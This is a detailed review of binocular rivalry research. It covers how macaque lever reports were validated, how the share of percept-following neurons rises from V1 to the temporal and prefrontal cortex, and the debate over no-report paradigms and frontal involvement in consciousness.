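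Logothetis describes the task in *Single units and conscious vision*. The monkeys held down the left lever while they saw a sunburst pattern, and the right lever while they saw any of a wide range of other pictures, including people, apes, butterflies and man-made objects. When the display was a physical blend of pictures, they had to release the lever or leave both alone. They did this reliably, even when the blend stayed on for an entire observation period, so they had not simply learned to always hold one lever or the other.

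The monkeys had learned to release the lever when shown blended pictures, so releasing it did not mean "I am unsure" or "I see nothing". They might also release it during rivalry when they saw something similar, but researchers can't confirm that a mixture in rivalry looks to a monkey like those blends.

Sheinberg and Logothetis also used flash suppression, which lets the experimenter determine which image the viewer sees. They showed one image to one eye for a second or two, then added a different image to the other eye. People see only the new image for the next couple of seconds, although the first is still there. The researchers could therefore predict the monkey's report while two conflicting images were on the screen. They could also reverse the order of the images to get the opposite report from the same final pair.

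The monkeys reported the new image, as people do. Of these checks, only this one has an expected answer while the two images conflict, but the sudden appearance of an image is also a cue. A monkey that had learned to report whatever appeared most recently would pass even if it could still see the first image. Ordinary rivalry has no such cue, so the two methods are more convincing together.

The competition between the images also doesn't depend entirely on the monkey being conscious. In *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014) found that flash suppression had a small but significant effect on V1 activity in anaesthetised macaques as well as awake ones. The visual system can therefore begin to favour one image over the other even when the monkey can't report either.

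### What could pass without experience?

A monkey could pass the catch trials by responding correctly to clear displays and still press at random during rivalry. Its reports would then be unlikely to show the human pattern of phase durations, and they would not show the contrast effect. A monkey that preferred one tilt would tend to make errors on the unambiguous displays. A monkey that always reported the image in one eye would stop switching during rivalry, and Leopold and Logothetis also varied which eye received which grating.

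A monkey that attends to only a small part of the image is harder to rule out. It could press the left lever whenever the stripes at the centre of its gaze tilted left, even if the rest of the image was still changing. Its presses would probably have the right durations and vary normally with contrast, because that part of the image would also undergo rivalry. Catch trials with mixtures would expose this strategy only if the monkey responded to the small part and ignored the rest. The monkey would still be reporting something it saw, but its reports would be a poor guide to its whole experience.

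A more basic possibility is that the monkey's lever presses followed the winning visual signal without depending on experience. Leopold, Fitzgibbons and Logothetis (1995), in *The Role of Attention in Binocular Rivalry as Revealed through Optokinetic Nystagmus*, found that two of the checks don't depend on reporting. They showed a woman gratings moving in opposite directions and inferred from her eye movements which grating was dominant. In one condition she reported the direction she saw. In the others she ignored the gratings and either counted tones or looked for an odd-coloured dot around them.

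Only one person completed all the conditions. Her phases became somewhat shorter when she was busy with another task. By one analyst's measurements, they averaged 2,998 ms when she reported the direction, 2,414 ms when she counted tones and 2,143 ms when she looked for dots. They still followed a gamma distribution, and changing one grating's contrast still mainly affected how long the other stayed dominant. She seems to have been an author of the study and one of the two analysts who marked the changes in her eye movements, though the second analyst got similar results.

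This is evidence that the human-like timing comes from rivalry rather than from deciding when to press. It also limits what the timing can prove about awareness. If the visual system produces the same pattern when nobody is reporting or attending to the images, a monkey's presses could show that pattern only because they were linked to the visual system's output. Simulated networks can alternate in a similar way, and nobody takes this alone as a sign that they see.

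Leon and Shadlen compare rivalry to a decision, because one unchanging stimulus can lead to either of two actions. On this view, the lever press indicates which interpretation has won. The checks support that much, but they include nothing like G.Y.'s commentary keys, which might let a monkey classify an image as unseen while still reporting which one had won.

The simplest explanation is still that the monkeys reported what they saw. They had intact vision, learned the task with clearly visible images, and behaved like people when those images were in rivalry. An explanation that leaves out visual experience would also have to cover their responses to the clear images, or include a reason why they began responding on a different basis during rivalry.

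### What two levers leave out

A monkey with two levers can report very little of what it sees, even if it reports truthfully. Yilmaz and colleagues found that people described an average of 2.6 to 3 kinds of transition for each pair of images. They mostly described the same kinds about a month later, so these were probably not just passing impressions or careless descriptions. Immediate switches were most common when both eyes saw moving dots, while waves that spread across the image were most common with gratings or with a grating and a photograph.

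These transitions also take up a lot of the viewing time. The median gap between key presses was 1.38 seconds, compared with 1.86 seconds for periods in which people reported a single image. Two of Leopold's three monkeys only had to respond when the image changed, so their records contain no such gaps. After one of these monkeys pressed the left lever, its record counted as "left" until it pressed the right one, even if it saw a mixture for part of that time.

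When a monkey presses depends on how much of an image it needs to see before reporting it. Leopold measured this in one monkey by varying how quickly one real grating replaced another. Each extra 100 milliseconds of fading delayed the monkey's response by about 43 milliseconds, which suggests that the new grating had to be roughly halfway in before the monkey would respond. Researchers can use this result to correct the timing of reports when one image fades smoothly into another. The correction may not work when the change spreads as a wave or forms a mosaic, because half the picture can then be perfectly clear while the other half has not changed.

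Yilmaz and colleagues recommend control displays that imitate the different kinds of transition people see. Researchers could show monkeys these displays and measure when the animals release one lever and press the other as a wave spreads or a mosaic clears. The researchers still wouldn't know which kind of transition a monkey saw during real rivalry, but they would know how much the timing of its reports could vary with the kind of transition.

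## Which macaque neurons follow the reported percept?

During rivalry, a small share of neurons in a monkey's V1, and most neurons in its inferior temporal cortex, change their firing when the monkey reports a different image. The share is intermediate in the areas between V1 and the inferior temporal cortex, which lies near the end of the object-recognition pathway. Researchers have found no such neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus. The overall trend is more certain than the percentages, which depend on the images, the choice of neurons and the rule for deciding whether a neuron follows the percept.

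### Testing one neuron

A visual neuron responds to stimuli in one small part of the scene, its receptive field, and usually responds more strongly to some stimuli than to others. Many V1 neurons prefer stripes at a particular tilt, for example, and some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex prefer faces. Researchers have to find a neuron's preference first, so that they can pit an image that excites it against one that does not.

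Leopold and Logothetis located each neuron's receptive field with a bar while the monkey looked at a spot. They adjusted the tilt, stripe width and size of a grating until the neuron fired strongly, and checked whether it responded to one eye or both. To produce rivalry, they showed this preferred grating to one eye and a grating at right angles to the other. The two eyes saw the preferred grating equally often, so they could separate the effect of the grating from the effect of which eye saw it.

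The researchers recorded the neuron's firing while the monkey reported its percept with the levers. They then aligned the firing with each lever response and averaged it separately for reports of the preferred grating and reports of the other grating. A neuron whose two averages differ is percept-modulated, meaning that its firing changes with the reported percept while the stimulus stays the same.

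Logothetis and Leopold describe an example neuron from V4, an area midway along the object pathway. It fired most about 300 to 400 milliseconds before the monkey reported the neuron's preferred tilt, and nearly stopped firing when the monkey reported the other one. A change in firing before the lever response is not surprising, because the two monkeys typically took 540 and 835 milliseconds to report a real change of grating.

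Eye movements could produce a false result because the gratings were only about one degree across, so a slight shift of gaze could move the receptive field partly off the grating and change the firing. The researchers therefore kept only the periods of rivalry in which the monkey's gaze stayed where the neuron responded well. Any remaining random movements would tend to hide real modulation rather than create it.

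### Counts from the thalamus to the temporal lobe

In a 1996 experiment that Logothetis describes, Lehky and Maunsell recorded from the lateral geniculate nucleus of alert monkeys viewing rival moving gratings. Signals from the two eyes arrive in separate layers of this nucleus, so it seems a natural place for the brain to block one eye's image. The neurons' firing did not rise and fall over time, as it should have if it followed the alternations of rivalry. Logothetis calls this conclusive, but the monkeys only had to look at a spot and did not report what they saw. Lehky and Maunsell therefore could not sort the firing by percept, which would have been a more sensitive test for small effects.

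The first recordings from monkeys that reported rivalry came from MT, the motion area also known as V5. In a 1989 experiment with moving stripes, Logothetis and Schall found neurons there whose firing changed with the direction the monkey reported. Leopold and Logothetis later put the proportion of such neurons in MT at 43 percent. But MT receives signals directly from V1, so its neurons might only have been passing on changes from V1.

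Leopold and Logothetis therefore recorded from V1, V2 and V4. Six of the 33 neurons in V1 and V2 were percept-modulated, compared with 26 of 68 in V4. They recorded near the border between V1 and V2 and could not reliably tell the two areas apart, but estimated that about half of the 33 neurons were in V1. The often-quoted figure of about 20 percent for V1 thus originally came from about 16 neurons.

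Most of the other neurons either fired at the same rate whichever grating the monkey reported or fired less throughout rivalry. Many neurons in these areas therefore responded to a grating while the monkey reported the other one.

Logothetis and David Sheinberg then recorded from the inferior temporal cortex and the superior temporal sulcus, a neighbouring groove where many neurons respond to faces. Damage to the inferior temporal cortex severely impairs a monkey's ability to recognise objects, even when its basic vision is intact. While the monkeys did the lever task with the sunburst pattern, the activity of about 90 percent of the neurons followed the reported percept. One neuron that responded best to a face in profile became active during rivalry only when the monkey reported the face.

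They also tested neurons with flash suppression. One face-selective neuron fired when the face was the new image and stopped when the face was the old one, although the same two images were on the screen in both cases.

| Area | Percept-modulated neurons | Neurons that fired more when their preferred image was suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral geniculate nucleus | None found (no reports) | None found |
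| V1 and V2 | 6 of 33 (18%) | None |
| V4 | 26 of 68 (38%) | 6 |
| MT | 43% | Some |
| Inferior temporal cortex and superior temporal sulcus | About 90% | None |

### Neurons that fire for the unseen image

Six of the V4 neurons fired more when the monkey reported the grating they did not prefer. One of them nearly stopped firing when the monkey reported the neuron's preferred tilt, and fired again when that tilt was suppressed. Logothetis and Schall had found similar neurons in MT.

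Logothetis and Leopold suggest that these neurons may help to suppress the losing image. They cite Levelt's finding that strengthening one image mainly shortens the other image's periods of dominance, which would make sense if one group of neurons supported seeing an image and a partly separate group suppressed it. This fits the behaviour, but the recordings did not show which other cells these neurons connect to or whether they inhibit anything.

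The researchers found no neurons in V1 and V2 that fired more during suppression, but this is only weak evidence that those areas have none. Only three of the six percept-modulated neurons in V1 and V2 had a clear preference for one tilt when both eyes saw the same grating. In V4, a third of the neurons with a clear preference fired more during suppression. If the proportion were the same in V1 and V2, a sample of three would still contain none about 30 percent of the time.

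Their absence from the temporal lobe is more informative, because so many neurons there followed the percept. Logothetis infers from this that temporal areas come after the stage where the visual system selects one image. On that view, neurons in V4 and MT are still affected by the competition between the images, while the temporal lobe mostly receives the outcome.

### What a percentage depends on

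The proportions are very uncertain because the samples are small. If the neurons were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 9 to 34 percent for V1 and V2 and about 28 to 50 percent for V4. The difference between V4 and the two earlier areas is borderline statistically significant. The gradient is convincing because the proportion in the temporal lobe is much higher.

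The result also depends on what counts as following the percept. The 26 V4 neurons usually counted include the six that fired for the suppressed grating and eight with no clear preference outside rivalry. Excluding both groups leaves 12 neurons that fired more when the monkey reported their preferred grating, or 18 percent of the V4 sample. The same exclusions leave three of 33 neurons in V1 and V2, or 9 percent. Both percentages are about half the usual ones, so the increase from these areas to the temporal lobe is even larger.

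Even these smaller groups are not firmly defined. In their earlier memo on the same experiment, Logothetis and Leopold also report 26 percept-modulated neurons in V4, but only ten of them fired more when their preferred grating was visible, and ten had no clear preference. Two neurons evidently changed category between the two accounts, which could easily happen to neurons near the threshold for significance.

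That threshold was a probability of 5 percent, so the test would be expected to pick out one or two of the 33 neurons in V1 and V2 by chance even if none followed the percept. Logothetis and Leopold also searched for the time window around the lever response in which each neuron's firing differed most between the two reports. A significance test in that window would pick out more neurons by chance, unless they corrected for the search. Conversely, a neuron with a weak but real effect could fail the test because the monkey had not made enough reports. These problems affect every area, so they are unlikely to have created the gradient, but they make it hard to say how many V1 neurons follow the percept.

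Variable reaction times could also have hidden some modulation in the lever task. If the monkey sometimes responds half a second after its percept changes and sometimes a full second after, lining up the firing with the lever responses blurs the change in firing. Bahmani and colleagues suggest this as one reason the 1996 count might be too low.

Flash suppression avoids the problem because the experimenter determines when the percept changes. Keliris, Logothetis and Tolias (2010), in *The role of the primary visual cortex in perceptual suppression*, used it in V1 and still found that only about 20 percent of neurons changed their firing with the percept, and that these changes were small compared with those caused by physically changing the image. They also measured local field potentials, which are slower electrical signals from many cells around the electrode, and found changes at 18 to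 22 percent of recording sites. Blurred timing is therefore probably not the main reason for the low count in V1. Keliris and colleagues leave open whether perception depends on particular types of V1 neuron, or on how closely neurons fire together, which measurements of firing rate would not detect.

Bahmani and colleagues obtained a far higher percentage in V1, but in anaesthetised monkeys. They recorded multi-unit activity, the combined spikes of several neurons near an electrode. The activity depended on which image had come second at 88 of 364 responsive sites in awake monkeys (24 percent) and at 20 of 31 in anaesthetised ones (65 percent). In both groups, the effect at the modulated sites was only about a quarter as large as the effect of a real change of image.

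The percentage of modulated sites was thus higher in the V1 of anaesthetised monkeys than in the V4 of awake monkeys reporting rivalry, although an anaesthetised monkey presumably sees nothing. Bahmani and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference between their two groups, which were different animals that viewed different stimuli. The anaesthetised monkeys were shown the two images, out of a set of 50, that had produced the most different responses, while the awake monkeys were shown small gratings. Still, the result shows that a high percentage of modulated sites is not by itself a sign of awareness.

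One weakness of flash suppression is that neurons fire less the longer an image stays on, so the response to the older image would fade even without suppression. Bahmani and colleagues estimated this fading from the period when only one image was present, and found that adding the second image reduced the response further. Interaction between the images therefore accounts for at least part of the effect.

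### The same neuron with different images

It may be a mistake to divide neurons into those that follow perception and those that don't. Maier, Logothetis and Leopold (2007), in *Context-dependent perceptual modulation of single neurons in primate visual cortex*, recorded from MT neurons while varying the stimuli. Small changes mattered more than they had expected, and a neuron that followed the percept with one stimulus might not follow it with another. They concluded that nearly all MT neurons that respond to the relevant visual features, rather than a fixed subset, can help to resolve the conflict between images.

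This changes what the 43 percent for MT means. If every neuron there followed the percept with about four image pairs out of ten, an experimenter who tested each neuron with a single pair would classify about 40 percent as percept-modulated, and might conclude that the other 60 percent never were. Testing each neuron with many pairs and counting any success would give nearly 100 percent.

Comparisons between areas have the same problem. The experimenters used moving stripes in MT, stationary gratings in V1, V2 and V4, and pictures of faces and objects in the temporal lobe. These choices were sensible, since a face would be a poor stimulus for most V1 neurons, but some of the difference between areas could come from the images or the tasks. For example, Logothetis and Leopold found five V4 neurons that distinguished tilts much better when the monkey had to report them than when it only had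 to look at a spot.

### Why brain scans of V1 look different

In people, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) has revealed much stronger effects of perception in V1. The method measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of very many neurons. According to *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network*, if one eye is shown a high-contrast grating and the other a low-contrast one, the fMRI signal in V1 usually rises when the person sees the high-contrast grating and falls when they see the low-contrast one.

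Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger, in *Continuous flash suppression modulates cortical activity in early visual cortex*, also found an effect in people. They hid an image shown to one eye by showing constantly changing patterns to the other, and compared these trials with trials in which both were shown to the same eye.

Alexander Maier and others found a similar discrepancy within monkeys, which suggests that it isn't simply a difference between human and monkey brains. In *Divergence of fMRI and neural signals in V1 during perceptual suppression* (2008), they measured both the fMRI signal and electrical activity in V1 of two monkeys. The signals agreed well when the researchers presented stimuli in the ordinary way. When a stimulus was still on the screen but perceptually suppressed, the fMRI signal dropped without a matching drop in the neurons' spiking. The human scans therefore don't show that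 the monkey recordings missed a large change in V1 spiking.

The fMRI signal may partly reflect input that reaches V1 from other areas without much changing how often neurons there fire. Bahmani and colleagues think that some of this input comes from higher areas and depends on the subject being engaged in a task. They cite a 2009 study by Melanie Wilke and colleagues on the thalamus, which includes the lateral geniculate nucleus and the pulvinar. Slow field potentials in the thalamus changed strongly with the percept when monkeys reported it, but not when they only kept their eyes still.

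Wilke's group used generalized flash suppression, a method that Wilke, Logothetis and Leopold had introduced, in which a pattern that appears around a target can make the target vanish. Neurons in the pulvinar fired differently depending on whether the monkey saw the target, but neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus did not. The geniculate finding supports Lehky and Maunsell's negative result, this time in monkeys that reported their percept. The difference between these two thalamic nuclei also means that the gradient is not simply between thalamus and cortex. The pulvinar exchanges signals with many cortical areas, so its neurons could be following changes that begin in the cortex.

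Imaging and neuronal recordings also give different results for the lateral geniculate nucleus. *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* cites imaging studies that found activity there related to the percept, and monkey recordings that found none. As with V1, the results may differ because the two methods measure different things.

### Single neurons in people

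Researchers can sometimes record from single neurons in people who have electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. For *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* (2025), Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys placed arrays of 96 electrodes in four such patients. The lateral occipital complex responds to shapes and objects. It lies on the outer surface of the brain, which electrodes in earlier human studies rarely reached.

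They tried flash suppression with three of the patients, using one picture of a face and one of a place. During the recordings the patients did not report what they saw, but they had confirmed beforehand that the first picture disappeared completely. Of the neurons tested, 23 of 36 (64 percent) met the criterion for following perception when it switched to the neuron's preferred picture, and 11 of 16 (69 percent) met it when perception switched away.

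The first criterion is lenient. A neuron met it by firing more after the preferred picture appeared and took over perception than when the non-preferred picture stayed on alone, so a neuron that responded to any face on the screen, seen or unseen, could also pass. The second criterion is stricter, because the neuron had to fire less than when the preferred picture stayed on alone, even though that picture was still in front of one eye. But adding a second picture might reduce a neuron's firing for reasons unrelated to awareness.

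The responses were also graded. All but one of the 36 neurons fired less when flash suppression made their preferred picture the visible one than when that picture physically replaced the other in both eyes. Vanhoyland and colleagues infer that some neurons there carry information about the image itself as well as what the person sees. They contrast this with the medial temporal lobe, deeper in the brain, where about two thirds of human neurons follow the percept in a more all-or-none way.

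The researchers trained a computer program, using only displays without rivalry, to tell from the neurons' firing whether a patient was looking at a face or a place. During rivalry, the program indicated the coming percept about 1.5 seconds before the patient pressed a button in three of the five arrays. In the V4 example, the lead was only 300 to 400 milliseconds, but some of the difference may come from how quickly each subject responded. One of the four patients could not tell the two pictures apart during rivalry, so the researchers could not compare that patient's neuronal firing with reports.

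Vanhoyland and colleagues put the proportion of neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex that follow the percept at 60 to 90 percent; the figure from the original experiment was 90 percent. Their own result of 64 to 69 percent falls within that range, which is encouraging for the comparison between species. But they used only one pair of pictures, and the criteria differed between studies, so a close match would be partly luck. They point out that a neuron that didn't follow the percept with their pair might have followed it with another.

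### Where the competition takes place

Before these recordings, the most influential theory was that rivalry occurs because monocular neurons in V1, which each respond to one eye, compete with each other. When the left eye's neurons dominated, they would stop the right eye's signal from reaching any later area. If so, the activity of monocular neurons should have changed most with the percept, and few neurons beyond V1 should have responded to the suppressed image.

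Leopold and Logothetis found that all but one of the neurons whose activity changed with the percept responded to both eyes, and that many neurons in V4 and MT kept responding to the suppressed image. They concluded that the competition is between representations of the two images, spread over several areas, rather than between the eyes. The evidence about monocular neurons is more limited than the rest, because only 16 of the 101 neurons responded to just one eye. The continued responses in later areas are harder to explain by competition between the eyes.

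Experiments on people support this conclusion. After someone stares at tilted stripes, vertical stripes seem to lean the other way. This after-effect is just as strong when rivalry hides the tilted stripes for part of the time. Neurons selective for tilt first appear in V1, so V1 must go on processing the stripes while they are unseen. After-effects from spiral motion and illusory contours, which depend on areas beyond V1, are weaker when the image is suppressed for part of the time. Like the neuron counts, the after-effects show that suppression increases beyond V1, but they don't rely on a monkey's report.

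V1 may still help to start the competition. Bahmani and colleagues infer from the effect under anaesthesia that it can do so without feedback from higher areas. They also describe a later model in which competition occurs at both early and late stages. The model comes from a review by Blake, who had been a leading proponent of the V1 theory, and Logothetis, who had been one of its main critics.

The gradient is strong evidence that a V1 neuron can respond to an image without the monkey reporting it. It is weaker evidence that the inferior temporal cortex produces the experience, because neurons there could follow the percept closely while receiving the result from another area. Logothetis also suggests that higher areas may cause the modulation in early ones by sending signals back. Researchers could test this by temporarily silencing the inferior temporal cortex while recording from V1 and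 V4 during rivalry. If the modulation disappeared in V4 but some remained in V1, the competition would probably start in the early areas, and the later ones would send the outcome back.

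## Do those neurons follow the percept or the act of reporting it?

Many neurons in a monkey's temporal and prefrontal cortex still follow the percept when the monkey doesn't have to report it, so reporting cannot explain all of their activity. But a monkey that isn't reporting an image may still attend to it or think about it. Researchers largely agree that neurons in the temporal cortex carry information about what the monkey sees, but they disagree about whether the prefrontal activity is part of seeing or a consequence of it.

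### What comes with a lever press

When a monkey in the lever task stops seeing a sunburst and starts seeing a face, it has to notice the change, remember which lever goes with faces, decide to switch, and move its hand. It may also start to expect juice. Because all of this happens when the percept changes, a neuron involved in any of these steps could look like one that follows the percept. Researchers could separate the hand movement from the percept by swapping the levers, but the monkey would still have to decide which image it was seeing.

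*No-report paradigms* (2015) argues that relying on reports has biased the search for the neural basis of experience. A no-report paradigm instead infers the percept from eye movements or the design of the stimulus, without asking for a report.

Wilke's group recorded from the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, while monkeys either reported what they saw or only watched. Field potentials followed the percept only when the monkeys reported it, but the neurons' spiking changed in much the same way in both conditions. Reporting therefore seemed to explain the changes in field potentials but not in spiking.

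Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022), in *The No-Report Paradigm*, object that the displays also differed between the two conditions. When the monkeys reported, the same display sometimes hid the target and sometimes did not, but when they only watched, each display either always hid it or never did. The change in field potentials might therefore have come from the ambiguity of the display. To use an ambiguous display without reports, researchers need another way to tell what the monkey sees.

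### Reading the percept from the eyes

When people or monkeys watch drifting stripes, their eyes slowly follow the stripes and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. If the stripes move up in one eye's image and down in the other's, the slow movements usually follow the direction a person reports seeing. Researchers can therefore infer the percept from recorded eye movements, as Leopold and colleagues did in 1995 with a woman while she counted tones.

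This works only with moving images. For faces and objects, Janis Hesse and Doris Tsao (2020) inferred the percept from where the monkey looked. They gave each eye's image its own fixation point, in a different place. Rivalry hides one image together with its point, so the monkey looks at the point in the image it sees. The monkey only has to look at a spot, as it does in most experiments.

Pupil size can also reveal the percept. In *Perceptual Rivalry* (2011), ten people watched a red and a green grating in rivalry, and their pupils were smaller while they reported seeing the brighter one.

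Researchers know what these signals mean only because they have compared them with reports. The ten people pressed buttons to indicate which grating they saw, and researchers also used button presses to establish that nystagmus follows the reported direction. Block explains in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019) that reports from some subjects validate a measure that researchers then use with others. When the monkeys have never reported a percept, researchers have to calibrate the measure with reports from people or other monkeys.

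The calibration is also imperfect. Laukkonen, Lewis-Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking rivalry with neural rhythms*, cite an accuracy of about 88 percent for nystagmus in people. They add that moving stripes attract attention, which may alter the rivalry.

Even if nystagmus accurately tracks which direction of motion is dominant, it may not show that the monkey is aware of anything. Nystagmus is a reflex, and rivalry does not require awareness. Block cites evidence of rivalry in fruit flies, and in people viewing patterns that were invisible to them. To conclude that the monkey sees the dominant motion, researchers have to assume that dominance accompanies awareness in monkeys as it does in people who report what they see.

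### The hidden face

Hesse and Tsao recorded from face patches, small regions of the temporal cortex where most neurons respond to faces. Many of these neurons followed the percept inferred from the monkey's gaze, even though the monkey did not have to report what it saw. This supports the earlier finding that most temporal neurons follow the percept in monkeys that report with levers.

Researchers could also decode the suppressed image from the neurons' activity, which is surprising if temporal neurons represent only what the monkey sees. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second when a face is dominant, 15 times when the face is suppressed, and 10 times when there is no face on the screen. The neuron clearly follows the percept, but it also fires slightly more when the face is suppressed than when it is absent. With enough neurons like this, a computer program could reliably detect the suppressed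 face.

A neuron can therefore count as percept-modulated and still carry information about an image the monkey doesn't see. Vanhoyland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the human lateral occipital complex, from patients who were not reporting what they saw during flash suppression. Both results suggest that reporting is not the main reason neurons in these areas follow the percept. They also mean that decoding an image from the temporal cortex is not enough to show that the subject sees it.

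### Prefrontal neurons without a report

The confound matters most in the prefrontal cortex, because this area helps to plan and choose actions. This area is also central to two kinds of theory of consciousness. Global workspace theories hold that a perception becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex makes it available to the rest of the brain. Higher-order theories hold that a perception becomes conscious when the brain also represents the perception itself, usually in the prefrontal cortex. Opponents of these theories think that sensory areas at the back of the brain are enough for seeing, and that the prefrontal cortex deals with what the subject then thinks and does.

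*Neuronal Discharges and Gamma Oscillations Explicitly Reflect Visual Consciousness* (Panagiotaropoulos et al., 2012) reports recordings from the lateral prefrontal cortex of macaques during flash suppression. The monkeys viewed faces and other complex images without having to report what they saw. The neurons' firing and the strength of electrical rhythms above 50 hertz followed the image the monkeys were presumably seeing. The suppressed image had only a weak effect on the firing.

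In flash suppression, however, a new image appears suddenly and triggers a strong signal forward from the visual areas. The prefrontal neurons might have been responding to that signal. Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore also recorded during spontaneous rivalry, when nothing on the screen changes (*Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, 2022).

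The researchers placed a 4-by-4-millimetre grid of electrodes in the lower part of the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. A grating drifted up or down in front of one eye for one or two seconds. The researchers then added a grating drifting the opposite way in front of the other eye, which usually suppressed the first. Both gratings stayed on, and the percept began to alternate between them by itself. In control trials, the display itself switched between the gratings. The monkeys earned juice for keeping their gaze within a large window around the images for the whole trial of 8 to 10 seconds, whatever they saw. Nobody had ever trained them to report or classify a direction of motion.

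Two of the researchers marked the changes of percept by inspecting the eye movements. They recorded 987 units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons that they could not separate. About a third responded more strongly to one direction in the control trials, and the table shows how those units responded when both gratings were on the screen.

| | Flash suppression | Spontaneous rivalry |
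|---|---|---|
| Units that preferred one direction in control trials | 342 | 364 |
| Fired more, on average, when that direction was dominant | 288 (84%) | 277 (76%) |
| Did so to a statistically significant degree | 184 (54%) | 147 (40%) |
| Fired significantly more when that direction was suppressed | 10 (3%) | 15 (4%) |

Among units with a strong preference (a *d′* above 1 between the two directions), the share that significantly followed the percept was 90 percent in flash suppression and 87 percent in rivalry. Kapoor and colleagues call this "remarkably similar" to results from the temporal lobe. But these percentages come from only 80 and 46 units, respectively, and the figures for all direction-selective units are much lower. In flash suppression, 60 percent of one monkey's selective units significantly followed the percept, compared with 21 percent of the other's. Some neurons may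 also have been counted more than once, because the researchers treated each of the six recording sessions separately.

Very few units fired more for the suppressed direction. Even if no units had followed the percept, the test would have picked out about nine in each column by chance, so there may be almost no units that really fired more for the suppressed direction. The prefrontal cortex resembles the temporal lobe in this respect, and not V4, as one would expect if the prefrontal cortex and temporal lobe both receive the outcome of an earlier competition.

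### Decoding the percept

Kapoor and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the pattern of activity for each direction of motion, using control trials with only one grating on the screen at a time. They then tested it on rivalry, with both gratings on the screen throughout. The classifier identified the dominant direction with up to 95 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the neurons had represented both gratings equally during rivalry, a classifier trained on the control trials would have done no better than guessing.

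The 95 percent comes from combining units recorded on different days and in both monkeys. A classifier trained and tested on rivalry within a single session was right 86 percent of the time on average. That is still high, particularly since some of the errors may come from the eye movements used to label the percept. A classifier trained on one day and tested on another was right only 58 percent of the time, possibly because the electrodes picked up different neurons.

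Even without levers, eye movements could still be a confound, because the monkey's eyes move up when it sees upward motion and many prefrontal neurons are active during eye movements. The researchers therefore showed single drifting gratings in two further conditions. In one, the monkey's eyes were free to follow the stripes, and in the other, it had to keep its gaze within one or two degrees of a central spot. A classifier trained on neural activity from either condition could identify the direction of motion in the other.

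During the first half-second, the units distinguished the directions equally well whether or not the eyes could move. After that, they distinguished them better when the eyes could move. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that this part of the prefrontal cortex carries a mixture of signals about motion and eye movements.

The control rules out eye movement as the whole explanation, though it used one grating at a time rather than rivalry. A monkey that holds its gaze on a spot while stripes drift past must suppress a reflex to follow them, whose direction depends on the stripes. Some of the remaining signal could reflect this suppressed movement.

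### Does the prefrontal cortex start the switch?

Dwarakanath and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratory, examined prefrontal activity before the percept changed. Jensen and Ferrante (2023), in *Prefrontal cortex oscillations update and stabilize consciousness during binocular rivalry*, describe the experiment, which again used two monkeys, drifting gratings and nystagmus. Beta oscillations at 20 to 40 hertz were stronger while the percept was stable and weakened before a switch, while slow fluctuations at 1 to 9 hertz grew stronger before a switch.

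The neurons' spiking indicated which direction the monkey was seeing, but neither rhythm did. This fits the laboratory's earlier flash suppression paper, *Desynchronization and rebound of beta oscillations* (2013), which describes beta activity falling and recovering during both conscious and unconscious processing. The rhythms may therefore affect how easily the percept changes without determining which image comes next.

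The timing alone doesn't establish Jensen and Ferrante's interpretation of the results, that changes in the percept originate in the prefrontal cortex. In Kapoor's control trials, the eye movements changed about 130 milliseconds after the gratings did. If the eyes lag by a similar amount in rivalry, some activity that seems to come just before a switch may come after it. The visual areas might also begin to favour the other image before the prefrontal cortex does, and these electrodes would not have detected that.

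Even the researchers studying monkeys are more cautious than Jensen and Ferrante. In their 2020 letter *Prefrontal Cortex and Consciousness*, Panagiotaropoulos, Dwarakanath and Kapoor write that the prefrontal cortex alone most likely does not cause the transitions, and that several areas probably have to interact.

### Why human scans pointed the other way

In 2014 Frässle and colleagues seemed to show that frontal activity in rivalry depended on reporting. They used fMRI to scan people who saw stripes drifting left with one eye and right with the other. In some periods, people pressed buttons to report the direction they saw. In others, they only watched, and the researchers inferred the percept from reflexive eye movements (nystagmus), which they had checked against the button presses. The researchers also measured activity during a replay, in which the stripes really changed direction,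 and subtracted it from the activity during rivalry. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes a "near-total reduction" in the remaining frontal activity when people stopped reporting.

Frässle and colleagues concluded that the frontal activity came from introspection and action, not perception. Their experiment measured something different from the monkey recordings, so the two results need not conflict. People see the same directions of motion in rivalry and replay, so subtracting replay activity from rivalry activity removes most of the activity that represents those directions. The remaining activity concerns how the switch came about. The prefrontal neurons that Kapoor and colleagues recorded fired in nearly the same way in rivalry and in physical alternation, so this subtraction would have removed most of their signal too.

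An fMRI scan might also miss such a signal without the subtraction. Kapoor and colleagues found sites with opposite preferences only about 0.4 millimetres apart. fMRI averages over much larger areas, so if half the neurons become more active and the other half less active, the average hardly changes.

The people who only watched may also have paid less attention. Duman and colleagues argue that when people have nothing to do, their minds drift between the display and daydreams. Some of the drop in frontal activity could then come from losing interest in the stripes. Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues, who also worked on the monkey recordings, made a related point in *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?* (2014), a response to Frässle's study. They agreed that researchers should exclude the consequences of perception, but warned against excluding relevant evidence too.

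Frässle's result is therefore good evidence that reporting inflated the frontal activity in earlier scans, but much weaker evidence that frontal neurons carry no information about what people see.

### The bored monkey

The philosopher Ned Block accepts that researchers can decode the percept from the prefrontal cortex without a report, but denies that this shows the prefrontal cortex is part of the basis of seeing. The monkeys spend hours looking at gratings that move up and down. With nothing else to do, a monkey might think about whichever direction of motion it sees, and the electrodes could be picking up those thoughts. Block calls this the "bored monkey" problem.

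The monkey's thoughts are a problem only if they change systematically with the direction of the stripes it perceives, which ordinary daydreams would not do. Kapoor's controls don't exclude such thoughts. A monkey that noticed "up" during rivalry would presumably also notice "up" when a single grating moved up, so a classifier trained on one condition would also work on the other.

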